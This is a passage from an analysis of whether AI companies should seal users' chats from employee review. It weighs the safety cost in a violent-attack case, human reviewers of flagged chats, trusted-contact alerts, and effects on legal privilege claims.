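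The safety risk of sealing chats is clearest in the Tumbler Ridge case. If OpenAI had sealed Van Rootselaar's chats, software inside the protected area could still have refused her requests, shown her a crisis line and perhaps closed her account. But no employee could have read the messages and recommended calling the police. After the attack, the families would have had to rely on whatever remained on her devices. Sealed computing could protect a company from victims' lawyers better than the privilege that Robbins fears.

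Supporters can reply that OpenAI's staff read her messages and the company still didn't call. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but a better reporting rule would be useless if nobody could see the chats.

Altman wants to keep automated monitoring and send the most serious cases to human reviewers. Reviewers could then read the flagged chats, and a court could demand them. Governments could also press the company to flag more. The software could instead alert a person the user had chosen without sending a transcript, as ChatGPT's trusted contact feature does. Without reviewers, though, it would send more false alarms.

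Sealed computing could also strengthen a claim to privilege. Rakoff relied partly on Anthropic's right to collect and disclose what Heppner typed, and that reason would largely disappear if the company could not read it. Heppner would still have had to explain why Claude should count as part of his conversation with his lawyers.
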